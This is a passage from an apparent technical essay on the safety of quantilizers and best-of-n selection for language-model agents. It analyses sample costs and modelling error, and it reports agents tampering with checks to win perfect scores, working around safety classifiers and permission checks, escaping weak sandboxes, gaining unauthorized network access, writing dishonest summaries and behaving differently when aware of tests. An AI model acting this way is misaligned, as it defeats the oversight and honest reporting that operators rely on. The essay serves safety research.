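Language-model agents now use several of these methods. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), agents typically search to the full depth of the task with 20 to 50 simulations and a high exploration constant c. Using so few simulations keeps the penalty fairly strong. With 50 simulations, five possible actions and c = 1, λ is 0.13. But an action valued 0.2 above the others would still get a probability of at least 36%, however rare it was under the base policy.

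Most of these agents can't list every possible action. The search in *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) samples a fixed number B of candidate actions from the current model at each new point in the tree, and computes the prior from their likelihoods relative to each other. If the candidates are drawn from the base policy, M is at most B^H, as it is for any method that chooses among B such draws at every step. This bound doesn't grow with the number of simulations, but it is far too large to be useful on a long task.

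*LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses PUCT to explain how a drug might act on a disease. A language model supplies both the prior and the value estimates. Each action must follow a link in a database of medical facts, and this restriction limits harm better than the prior does.

*NeSyFS* (2026) draws on twisted sequential Monte Carlo for an agent that sees only part of its environment. The agent normally acts on its first proposal, but a reflection module checks every action. If the module rejects several proposals in a row, the agent copies its knowledge graph and plans ahead by simulation. The agent therefore departs furthest from its usual behavior when its usual proposals have failed, and averaging the density ratio over all steps would hide this.

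The robot planner in *Improving Pre-Trained Vision-Language-Action Policies with Model-Based Search* (2025) comes closest to a quantilizer. It sets Q to zero in the PUCT formula, so only the pretrained robot policy guides the search, and it stops at the first simulated success. One reason the paper gives for leaving out value estimates is that they may be wrong. The search tries its candidates in a fixed order of preference. The quantilizer's cap would apply if the planner instead drew independent rollouts until one succeeded.

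## How sample requirements grow with the length of the task

An agent that draws independent rollouts until one succeeds may take a very long time on a long task. How long depends on whether the user fixes the fraction q to select from or the standard that the selected rollout must meet.

About 1/q rollouts are enough at any horizon if the user fixes q, though each rollout takes more compute as the task gets longer. If the user instead fixes how good a run must be, q has to shrink as tasks get longer. Suppose the base policy gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, and the user wants a run without mistakes. The share of flawless rollouts for a task of H steps is 0.95^H, so the agent needs 13 rollouts on average to get one for a 50-step task, about 170 for 100 steps, and 1.4 × 10^11 for 500 steps.

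If the base policy has a small error rate ε per step, a flawless job of H steps takes roughly e^(εH) rollouts, where εH is the expected number of mistakes per job. A policy that gets 99% of its steps right needs about 150 rollouts for a flawless job of 500 steps, fewer than a policy that gets 95% right needs for 100 steps. On long tasks, improving the base policy therefore helps far more than drawing extra rollouts.

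### The same n achieves less on longer tasks

Many scores give credit for partial success. Suppose each of the H steps adds to the score independently, with a standard deviation of one point, so the total has a standard deviation of √H points. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-100 gains about 2.5 × √H points in total, or 2.5/√H per step. This is about 0.5 points per step at H = 25 and 0.05 at H = 2,500.

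To keep the gain at 0.5 points per step, the number of rollouts n must grow exponentially with the number of steps H. At 100 steps, the total gain must be 5 standard deviations, which takes about two million rollouts. At 2,500 steps, it must be 25 standard deviations, which takes more than 10^130 rollouts.

This dilution helps safety because it keeps a typical step very close to the base policy. The KL divergence of best-of-100 from the base policy is at most 3.6 nats, which averages out to 0.0014 nats per step over 2,500 steps. But M, the most that selection can multiply a trajectory's probability, can still be 100, and there is no dilution when the score depends on a single decision. If 1% of base rollouts tamper with the checks at one step and get the top score as a result, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time, however long the task is.

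### How many draws a given target needs

The same growth appears when using draws from the base policy to reproduce another distribution. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) study a method that estimates an average under a target distribution by weighting each base sample by its density ratio. A developer could use it to estimate a new policy's average cost from old logs. They prove that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient if the log density ratio stays close to its average under the target, where KL is the target's KL divergence from the base distribution. With far fewer samples, the method can't reliably estimate even the average of a function that always equals 1.

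For a long sequence of independent steps, importance sampling needs roughly e^D rollouts, where D is the KL divergence of the target policy from the base policy, summed over the steps. Suppose the base policy takes the better of two options half the time and the target takes it 90% of the time. The divergence is then 0.37 nats per step, so importance sampling needs about 10^8 rollouts for 50 steps and 10^16 for 100.

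The required sample size does not always grow exponentially with the length of the task. In another of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, the base distribution builds a path across an n × n grid by moving up or right at random until it reaches the far edge. The target gives every such path the same probability. The two distributions differ only in when the path tends to reach the edge, so the required sample size grows as √n. On a 100 × 100 grid, a path has 200 steps, but exp(KL) is about 4.4.

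*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the result for rare events, where the relevant divergence is that of the target conditioned on the event. Suppose the base policy destroys the database in one of every 10,000 episodes, and a developer wants to know how often a new policy does so. If the new policy destroys it in the same ways, only more often, the divergence is log 10,000. The developer then needs roughly 10,000 recorded base episodes, enough to contain one disaster on average.

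Block and Polyanskiy study a problem closer to best-of-n, in which a rule must select one of n draws so that the distribution of its output is within total variation distance ε of the target. How many draws suffice depends on which measure of the target's distance from the base policy is known. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Known about the target | Draws that suffice | Growth in the two-option example |
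|---|---|---|
| Maximum density ratio M | M | M = 1.8^H |
| Average density ratio C | C/ε | C = 1.64^H |
| KL divergence | exp(KL/ε) | exp(KL) = 1.44^H |

Block and Polyanskiy prove nearly matching lower bounds, so dividing by ε in the last row is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose the target takes some action in 2% of episodes and the base policy takes it in 1 of 100 million. The KL divergence is only 0.27 nats, but a method that returns one of a million base-policy rollouts can take the action in at most 1% of episodes, which falls short of the target by at least one percentage point. The rule of exp(KL) samples does not apply here because the log density ratio is far from its average whenever the target takes the rare action.

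Return-conditioned models can need exponentially many trajectories even when the world is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task that starts with a choice between two routes. The better route offers 1 point per step, but the base policy takes the action that earns it only 10% of the time. The worse route offers half a point per step, and the base policy takes the earning action half the time. The probability of earning k points is therefore proportional to 0.1^k on the better route and 0.25^k on the worse one. Conditioning on any return up to about H/2 points, where H is the number of steps, favors the worse route. Only the better route can yield a higher return, and the base policy reaches one with probability at most 10^(−H/2). For 50 steps, the model would need about 10^25 trajectories.

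Dynamic programming needs fewer samples because it works out the best action in each state from individual transitions, so each transition only has to appear somewhere in the samples. However, the policy it would find, which earns a point at every step, has an M of around 10^49.

### Coverage by the base model

Training the base model further doesn't generally remove the limit. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study algorithms that may sample from the base model and from any model they can reach by adjusting d parameters. The target is the policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, with rewards on a scale of about 0 to 1. Unless the algorithm learns the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible answers, the number of samples it needs is at least proportional to the smallest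 of

M, exp(1/(2β)) and exp(β²d/2),

where M is the target's maximum density ratio, a measure of how poorly the base model covers good answers.

The proof uses a problem with a single hidden good answer. The algorithm can either try parameter settings blindly, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or keep drawing from the base model until the answer appears. This limit applies to the number of samples, not the number of rewards the algorithm must observe. Earlier work had shown that the number of rewards can stay small even when M is very large. SpannerSampling, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, also needs few rewards, and its number of samples is polynomial in M.

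The middle quantity in the bound reflects that a modest target needs few samples at any trajectory length. M never exceeds exp(1/β), so if β is 0.2 and the reward for a whole trajectory stays between 0 and 1, M is at most about 148 whether the trajectory has 50 steps or 5,000.

Coverage doesn't always get worse with length. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a graph-reasoning task at several lengths. The KL divergence between the training data's distribution and the models grew in proportion to length, which by a general bound would suggest that best-of-n needs exponentially many draws. But the share of the data to which a model gave a probability at least N times too low did not grow with length, and best-of-n still worked.

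KL divergence and coverage can differ sharply for the same model. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 but never appears in the training data, and the model assigns it zero probability. The KL divergence of the true distribution from the model is then infinite, even though the model misses only 0.01% of cases.

### Search can make a large M cheap

Foster and colleagues also show that when the target can be written as a step-by-step policy in their class, an algorithm that explores at each step can depend on coverage per step instead of coverage per sequence. Rohatgi and colleagues show how much this can reduce the work. If the density ratio is at most 2 at each step, drawing complete 50-step sequences can take up to about 10^15 attempts, while the exact stepwise rule takes a number of operations roughly proportional to 2 × 50.

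When value estimates are wrong by at most a constant factor, VGB, the backtracking method, needs a number of operations that grows as H³, apart from logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps. Rohatgi and colleagues say a simple change reduces this to H². If the estimates are accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker and the number of operations grows as H⁵. A task with ten times as many steps then needs 100,000 times as many operations, which is a large increase but far smaller than exponential growth would produce.

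The value estimates are hard to get. Rohatgi and colleagues note that computing exact values is usually intractable, and they cite *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* for the point that sampling can be intractable without information about partial outputs. Learning values from base rollouts doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. If only 1 rollout in 10^11 succeeds, a training set of a million rollouts will almost certainly contain no successes.

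Search takes far fewer samples when progress is easy to check along the way. Suppose the server agent can tell after every 50 steps whether it has made a mistake. On a 500-step job with 95% success per step, it saves a snapshot after each stage it completes without a mistake and repeats only the stages that fail. Each of the ten stages takes 13 attempts on average, so the whole job takes 130 attempts of 50 steps, or as many steps as 13 complete rollouts. An agent that can check only at the end needs 1.4 × 10^11 rollouts on average.

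Both agents produce flawless runs with the same distribution, and M is 1.4 × 10^11 for both, but the agent with snapshots reaches this M with very little sampling. Suppose the base policy takes a shortcut in 5% of stages, the shortcut always looks flawless, and the total share of flawless stages is still 7.7%. Suppose also that the database is lost only if all ten stages take the shortcut. The base policy then loses it in 1 of 10^13 jobs. The agent with snapshots takes the shortcut in 65% of the stages it keeps, so it loses the database in 1.3% of jobs. Best-of-100 on complete rollouts would lose it in at most 1 of 10^11 jobs.

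As with selection at each step, the snapshots are much less dangerous if all damage happens within a single stage and the stages don't influence one another. The total expected cost then grows by a factor of at most 13, so checking progress in stages is reasonable when an engineer can rule out harm that builds up across stages.

In best-of-n, raising the limit on M by one requires one more rollout. This link between computation and selection is useful for a quantilizer because it makes strong selection expensive, though *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* treats it as a defect. At the $0.72 per rollout that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues paid for desktop tasks, an M of one million would cost $720,000 per job, so few users would reach it by accident. This safeguard weakens as computation gets cheaper, and a developer can bypass it by training a model on selected rollouts over several rounds.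 With search, the developer has to set the limit on M deliberately, because they can't tell from the bill that it has become too large.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The exponential growth in these examples comes from assuming the same chance of failure at every step. Ord (2025) tests a version of this assumption in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, using data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each task takes a human. Ord finds that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fits the results about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter.

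If an agent fails at a constant rate over the course of a task, it has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the task length squares the success probability and therefore squares the average number of rollouts needed for one success. The best agent in METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a half-life of 59 minutes. It would need about 280 attempts per success on an eight-hour task and about 2 × 10^12 on a 40-hour task. Doubling the half-life, which took about seven months at the pace METR measured, would reduce the number of attempts for the eight-hour task from 280 to about 17.

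A constant failure rate fits the data only approximately. It implies that the length an agent can handle with 80% success is 0.32 times its half-life, but METR measured 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Humans depart from the pattern much more. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate implies 0.4% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, which halves the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) Humans may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the data may mix people of different ability.

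Later analyses seemed to show that agents, too, become less likely to fail as a task goes on, and Ord himself accepted this in February 2026. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates by task length can't support that conclusion. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the hard ones account for most failures at short lengths, and the long tasks that agents complete are mostly easy. The average success curve then flattens even if the failure rate within every task is constant or rising.

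Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish between these explanations. At a constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task that is equally hard per minute. Zhao therefore compares the curve for two successes with the curve for one. In his model, two runs of length t both succeed as often as one run of length 2^(1/k) × t, where k is 1 if the failure rate is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises.

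In two public releases of METR's data, none of the main analyses gave a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1, so there is no evidence that the failure rate falls. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault, the interval was entirely below 1 for all five of the strongest models in the first release and for three of the five models he could test in the second. But when he used only tasks that METR had timed with actual human attempts, it was not entirely below 1 for any of the ten strongest models.

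A value below 1 could mean that mistakes compound, or that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Zhao says the data can't distinguish these explanations, and that telling them apart would take experiments with the same task at several lengths. The estimates also assume that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.

For best-of-n, the differences between tasks matter more than whether the failure rate rises or falls. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Extra attempts therefore help less than they would if every task had the average success rate. The table uses Zhao's model to show the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, for an agent that succeeds 50% of the time at some task length and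 9% of the time at ten times that length.

| Assumption | Original length, 2 attempts | Ten times the length, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks of the same length are equally hard | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| Constant failure rate that differs between tasks (1/k = 1) | 67% | 40% |
| 1/k = 0.5, close to the estimates for the strongest models | 59% | 21% |

The exact figures in the last two rows depend on the assumed spread of difficulty, but other data show the same pattern. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, at least one of the Qwen model's 16 runs succeeded on 51% of the coding tasks. If the tasks had all been equally hard for the model, that figure would have been 98%. An average success rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing n, because two rollouts are enough for some tasks, while a thousand may all fail on others.

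### The base policy's own risk

Longer jobs also give the base policy more chances to do harm. If it destroys the database in 1 of 10,000 jobs of 50 steps, and the risk per step is constant, it does so in about 1 of 1,000 jobs of 500 steps. The quantilizer's bound is a multiple of this rate, so the largest n that keeps the bound at 1% falls as jobs get longer, while the n needed for a flawless run rises. The table assumes 95% success per step.

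| Steps | Rollouts needed for a flawless run | Base disaster rate | Largest n for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 170 | 1 in 5,000 | 50 |
| 200 | 28,500 | 1 in 2,500 | 25 |
| 500 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

The two requirements meet at about 80 steps. For longer tasks, the user has to accept some mistakes, accept more risk, or find a better base policy.

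Perfect scores also become less trustworthy as tasks get longer. Suppose the base policy gets a perfect score by tampering with the checks in 1 of 10,000 runs, regardless of length. At 100 steps, honest flawless runs are common enough that only 1.7% of perfect scores are fake. At 200 steps, honest flawless runs are rarer than tampering, and 74% of perfect scores are fake. An agent that keeps sampling until it finds a perfect score will then usually return a fake one.

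## When the base policy is itself a learned imitation

Every bound so far is a multiple of the disaster rate of the policy the agent samples from. For the server agent, that policy is a model of the company's engineers. If the company knows only the engineers' own disaster rate, say one lost database in 10,000 jobs, it also has to allow for the model's errors.

### The bound with modeling error

Let P be the distribution of the engineers' trajectories and P̂ the model's. Suppose the hidden cost of a trajectory lies between 0 and C, and let TV be the total variation distance between P and P̂. The model's expected cost can then exceed the engineers' by at most C × TV. Selection multiplies the model's cost by at most M, so

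expected hidden cost ≤ M × (true base cost + C × TV).

With M = 100, C = 1, a true base cost of 0.0001 and a distance of 1%, the bound is 100 × 0.0101 = 1.01, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The worst case occurs if the model destroys the database in 1.01% of its rollouts and these score highest. They then fill the entire top 1%, so the quantilizer always picks one of them, while best-of-100 does so in 64% of jobs. To keep the bound at 2%, the distance would have to be at most 0.0001, no larger than the true base cost.

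The company can avoid the distance term by testing the model directly. About 30,000 clean episodes would establish the model's own disaster rate, however badly it imitates the engineers, but only for jobs like the ones in the test.

### How errors add up over a trajectory

Suppose that at every step, the model's distribution over actions is within a distance ε of the engineers'. We can match the random choices of an engineer and the model so that they agree as often as possible. If they have agreed so far, they choose different actions at the next step with probability at most ε, so they agree on all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. The distance between their distributions over whole trajectories is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H, which is roughly Hε when Hε is small.

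Over 50 steps, an error of 1% per step allows a distance of 39%. Keeping the distance to 1% requires a per-step error of about 1 in 5,000, and keeping it to 0.01% requires 1 in 500,000.

A developer can't confirm that the errors are this small from the training loss. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats from the engineers to the model would guarantee a distance of at most 1%. But Chen and colleagues point out that a developer generally can't compute this divergence, because it depends on the engineers' probabilities, which are unknown. Part of the loss comes from the engineers' own unpredictability, and a developer can't tell how much from the loss alone.

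### What behavioral cloning guarantees

The usual analysis of behavioral cloning counts wrong actions. When each step can earn a point, its bound on lost reward grows with the square of the horizon, because an early mistake can lose the reward from every later step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that training with log loss can avoid this quadratic growth.

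Log loss adds up the negative log probabilities of the demonstrated actions, so minimizing it amounts to finding the model that makes the whole trajectories most likely. Each trajectory then counts as a single observation, whatever its length. Let the squared Hellinger distance h² be the sum of (√P(τ) − √P̂(τ))² over all trajectories. If the model is the best fit among |Π| candidate policies, and one of these is exactly the demonstrators' policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

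h² ≤ 2 × log(|Π|/δ)/n,

where n is the number of demonstrations. H does not appear. It can return through |Π|, though. If the model has separate parameters for each step, log |Π| grows with H, while a transformer uses the same parameters throughout.

For rare disasters, this result is more useful than it first looks. Since TV is at most h, an h of 1% gives only the useless bound above. But for a cost between 0 and C, the Hellinger distance also implies that

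model's expected cost ≤ (√(true base cost) + h × √C)².

If h = 0.01 and the engineers' disaster rate is 0.0001, the model's disaster rate is at most 0.0004, four times as high, and the bound at M = 100 is 4%. Unlike total variation, the Hellinger distance is sensitive to large relative errors in rare events.

With a million candidate policies and δ at 5%, reaching h = 0.01 takes about 336,000 demonstrations. A large network can represent far more than a million policies, so certifying a particular model takes much less data if it is tested directly.

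In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues found that the imitator did not lose more reward in longer episodes when total reward was rescaled to the same range. Results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut. They also prove that imitation is easier when the demonstrator is deterministic. The chance that the model departs from such a demonstrator at any point in the episode is at most 8 × log(|Π|/δ)/n, so about 13,000 demonstrations would bring it down to 1% in the same example. But a quantilizer has little to select from when the demonstrator always does the same thing.

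### When the model can't match the demonstrators

The assumption that some candidate policy matches the demonstrators exactly is strong. For example, a model that sees only the last 20 steps can't reproduce the behavior of an engineer who remembers making a backup at step 3. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that the horizon H matters again when no candidate matches exactly. Even if the best candidate's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrators is only ε², minimizing log loss can select a candidate whose squared distance is about ε² × H.

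If we ignore constant factors, an ε² of 0.0001 becomes 0.005 over 50 steps. The model's disaster rate could then be as high as 0.65%, so at M = 100 the bound on the chance of losing the database is 65%. Rohatgi and colleagues show that no training objective that adds up a loss for each step can avoid this factor of H in general. A different estimator can, but it requires an impractical optimization. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm does much better, even for a simple class of models.

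The result depends on how we measure the misfit. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) uses the KL divergence from the demonstrators to the model over whole sequences. By this measure, log loss comes within a constant factor of the best candidate at any horizon, while the error from limited data grows in proportion to H. More demonstrations reduce that error but not the misfit. This is consistent with Rohatgi and colleagues' result, because a candidate can be close in Hellinger distance but far in KL divergence. Xu and colleagues also assume a limit on how far any candidate underestimates an action's probability, though a developer worried about disasters would rather have a limit on how far it overestimates one.

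The coverage results for best-of-n have the same gap. Suppose a model reproduces the engineers' behavior 99% of the time and destroys the database the other 1%. It gives every good trajectory at least 99% of the probability the engineers would give it, so its coverage is excellent and best-of-n will find good rollouts as easily as before.

Demonstrators also make mistakes. A model that copies the engineers' slips keeps their disaster rate, so the bound still applies, but the company may want a model of what the engineers meant to do. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a demonstrator who takes a random wrong action with probability η at each of H steps. Learning the error-free policy from recorded trajectories can take a number of demonstrations that grows roughly as (1 − η)^(−H). When η is 5%, this number grows as fast as the number of rollouts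 that an agent with 95% reliability at each step needs for a flawless run.

The growth is only polynomial if the demonstrator gives an action for each state the learner reaches in its own episodes. Sriraman and colleagues found that this training clearly beat cloning in tests on modular addition and grade-school math with noisy teachers. For the server agent, engineers would have to review the model's rollouts instead of just supplying logs.

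### An agent that stays close to an imitator

All these theorems bound the average error over situations that the demonstrators encounter, so they allow large errors in situations that almost never arise. An agent that pursues a score may benefit from those errors. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty toward an imitator therefore gives much less protection than a penalty toward the people it imitates.

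The problem arises because divergence depends on direction. Suppose the demonstrator never takes some action, the imitator takes it with a tiny probability, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The divergence from demonstrator to imitator is tiny and the divergence from agent to imitator is zero, but the divergence from agent to demonstrator is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves, with more weight on shorter programs. Any hypothesis that fits the data has a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then switches to pursuing near-maximal reward. If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the variant starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, and no data from before the event can change that ratio. When the event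 occurs, the imitator must therefore give the switched behavior a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ), so an agent can adopt that behavior with a KL divergence from the imitator of only about Δ bits.

This penalty doesn't depend on how long the agent keeps behaving that way, and more training data hardly helps. New data rules out twins whose triggering event has already occurred, but other simple events have yet to occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

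One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. A reinforcement-learning agent wrote a teacher's lines, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive each reply was. Mixtral was also the base policy for the teacher, and the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

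The agents, acting as teachers, learned to say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The 20-nat agent used much of its budget early to establish this pattern. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern used almost none of the budget. The 10-nat agent was only moderately successful. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's own teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

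A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior that occurs in 1 of 22,000 episodes occur in every episode. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the agent's behavior was probably further from that of the people in the training data than from Mixtral's. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because the theorem relies on near-optimal strategies being simple in general, not just on silence being simple, and because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian.

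### Whether a cap on M escapes the argument

Capping M weakens the argument considerably but doesn't defeat it. If the imitator gives the switched behavior a probability of 1 in 22,000, a KL budget of 10 nats lets the agent use it in every episode, while an M of 100 limits it to 0.45% of episodes. With the same cap, the limit is about 1 episode in 10,000 at Δ = 20 bits and nearly 10% of episodes at Δ = 10. At Δ = 6, the cap has no effect.

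The cap is still relative to the imitator, so any behavior the imitator wrongly assigns probability to counts as part of the base policy. Testing the imitator on ordinary jobs doesn't reveal this probability, because its behavior switches only after something new happens. A cap on whole trajectories does at least limit how often the agent can itself cause the new event.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator. It keeps a set of hypotheses that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the leftover probability, it asks a person for help. If the true description of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never overrates an action. They use this to repair the KL penalty, and it repairs the quantilizer's bound in the same way:

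Q(τ) ≤ M × P̂(τ) ≤ M × P(τ).

The distance term disappears, and expected cost is again at most M times the demonstrators' own. But the agent must hand over the job when a selected rollout contains a request for help. If it discards such rollouts and draws again, the probabilities of the remaining rollouts rise, and when 90% of rollouts contain a request for help, M can grow tenfold.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator at a useful scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, because all the models might miss the same hypothesis.

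### Selecting harder from a generative model

Jermyn reaches a related conclusion about language models in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. He argues that the natural way to build a quantilizer is to prompt a model of human text for the plan of a good person attempting the task, draw several plans, and keep the best. A single draw is about as safe as a random good person and no more capable. Taking many draws, or prompting for extraordinary ability, leads to plans from authors to whom the model assigns lower and lower probability. Such an author might be a biologist more gifted than any now alive, or a deceptive AI posing as a good human.

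Quantilization also provides little optimization for the computation it uses. Selecting the top fraction q provides log₂(1/q) bits of optimization but takes about 1/q samples, so 10 bits take about 1,000 samples and 20 bits take about a million. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful, and that a bigger model would probably be a better use of the computation.

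Counting bits can understate the benefit. If 1 plan in 1,000 solves a problem and a test recognizes the solution, drawing 1,000 plans raises the success rate from 0.1% to 63%. The objection about unlikely authors is stronger because it is based on a specific source of modeling error. If the model writes as a deceptive AI in 1 of 10,000 plans and those plans look best, best-of-100 returns one of them about 1% of the time, even if no trusted person would write such a plan.

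One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimizers when the training data is safe and the task needs only mild selection, and were never meant to make generative models safer. The commenter expected unsafe training data to matter more than the statistical trade-off, and suggested training a student model on the selected outputs to save computation. The commenter seems right about the purpose, but the user still has to find a safe base policy.

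Another commenter objected that the guarantee needs an upper limit on hidden cost. Jermyn agreed and doubted that useful limits exist. The guarantee needs only a finite average cost when the base policy is exact, but the objection holds for a learned policy because the modeling error is multiplied by the cost limit, C. A model that is wrong in only one trajectory in a billion can still have an unlimited expected cost if that trajectory can do unlimited harm.

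A third commenter suggested raising the standard gradually through online generative modeling. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden jump to simulating a deceptive AI, but he found it plausible that a gradual path could also lead to a dangerous model.

### Base rates for today's agents

Most deployed agents no longer imitate people, because developers start with a model of human text and then train it heavily by reinforcement learning, which selects for high scores over many rounds. A developer could use the original text model as the base policy, but it would be a weak agent, and malicious and careless people wrote some of its training text.

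The quantilizer's bound requires only a base policy with low expected harm, which need not be human. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can serve as the base policy if someone measures how often it does harm in ordinary use. The guarantee is then relative to that agent's record, so how far the agent departs from human behavior doesn't matter.

Several developers published such measurements in 2026. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model responses), sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Anthropic reported the same upper limit for attempts by Claude Opus 5 to get around classifiers or network restrictions. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports clearly dishonest behavior in fewer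 than 0.0002% of completions. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months, and according to IT Brief UK, none reached the highest severity level.

If a 50-step job takes 50 completions, the rate per job is at most 50 times the rate per completion. For OpenAI's figure, even 10 million clean trajectories would show only that the rate is below 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence, provided the monitor misses nothing. The table shows the largest M that keeps the quantilizer's bound at 1% of jobs.

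| Behavior counted as the hidden cost | Highest rate per 50-step job | Largest M for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Working around safeguards | 0.5% | 2 |
| Clear dishonesty | 0.01% | 100 |
| Misconduct of the highest severity | 0.00003% | 33,000 |

The largest acceptable M therefore depends mainly on which harm the user wants to limit. An M of 2 allows little more than choosing the better of two rollouts. The true rates per job may be lower because several bad completions can belong to the same job, or higher if the monitors miss some.

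The chance of seeing a rare harmful action depends as much on whether the runs give the model an opportunity for it as on the number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Three of the cases came from about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which internet access seemed possible, a rate of 1 in 47,000. A later scan of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found no others as severe, which makes the overall rate 1 in 120 million. The right rate for a new deployment depends on which set of transcripts its jobs resemble.

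The rate can rise in stress tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from a deliberately weak sandbox where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, and the older Mythos 5 did so in 39%. If 1% of a company's jobs were like these, they alone would cause violations in 0.03% of all jobs with the newer model and 0.4% with the older one. The largest M for a 1% bound would then be 32 for the newer model and 2.6 for the older one. Honesty also depends on the situation. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote a dishonest summary 4.6% of the time when asked to describe a failed coding session.

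Low failure rates in tests are weaker evidence if the model recognizes the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, and that Anthropic gave little indication of how this changed the model's behavior. Ordinary use also produces failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI then paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories.

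Selection may also come close to its worst case for the most common of these behaviors, getting around restrictions to complete the user's task, which Anthropic found in both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. A rollout that bypasses a broken permission check can pass more of the server agent's checks than one that stops to ask. If 0.5% of rollouts do this and they always score highest, best-of-10 returns one in 4.9% of jobs.
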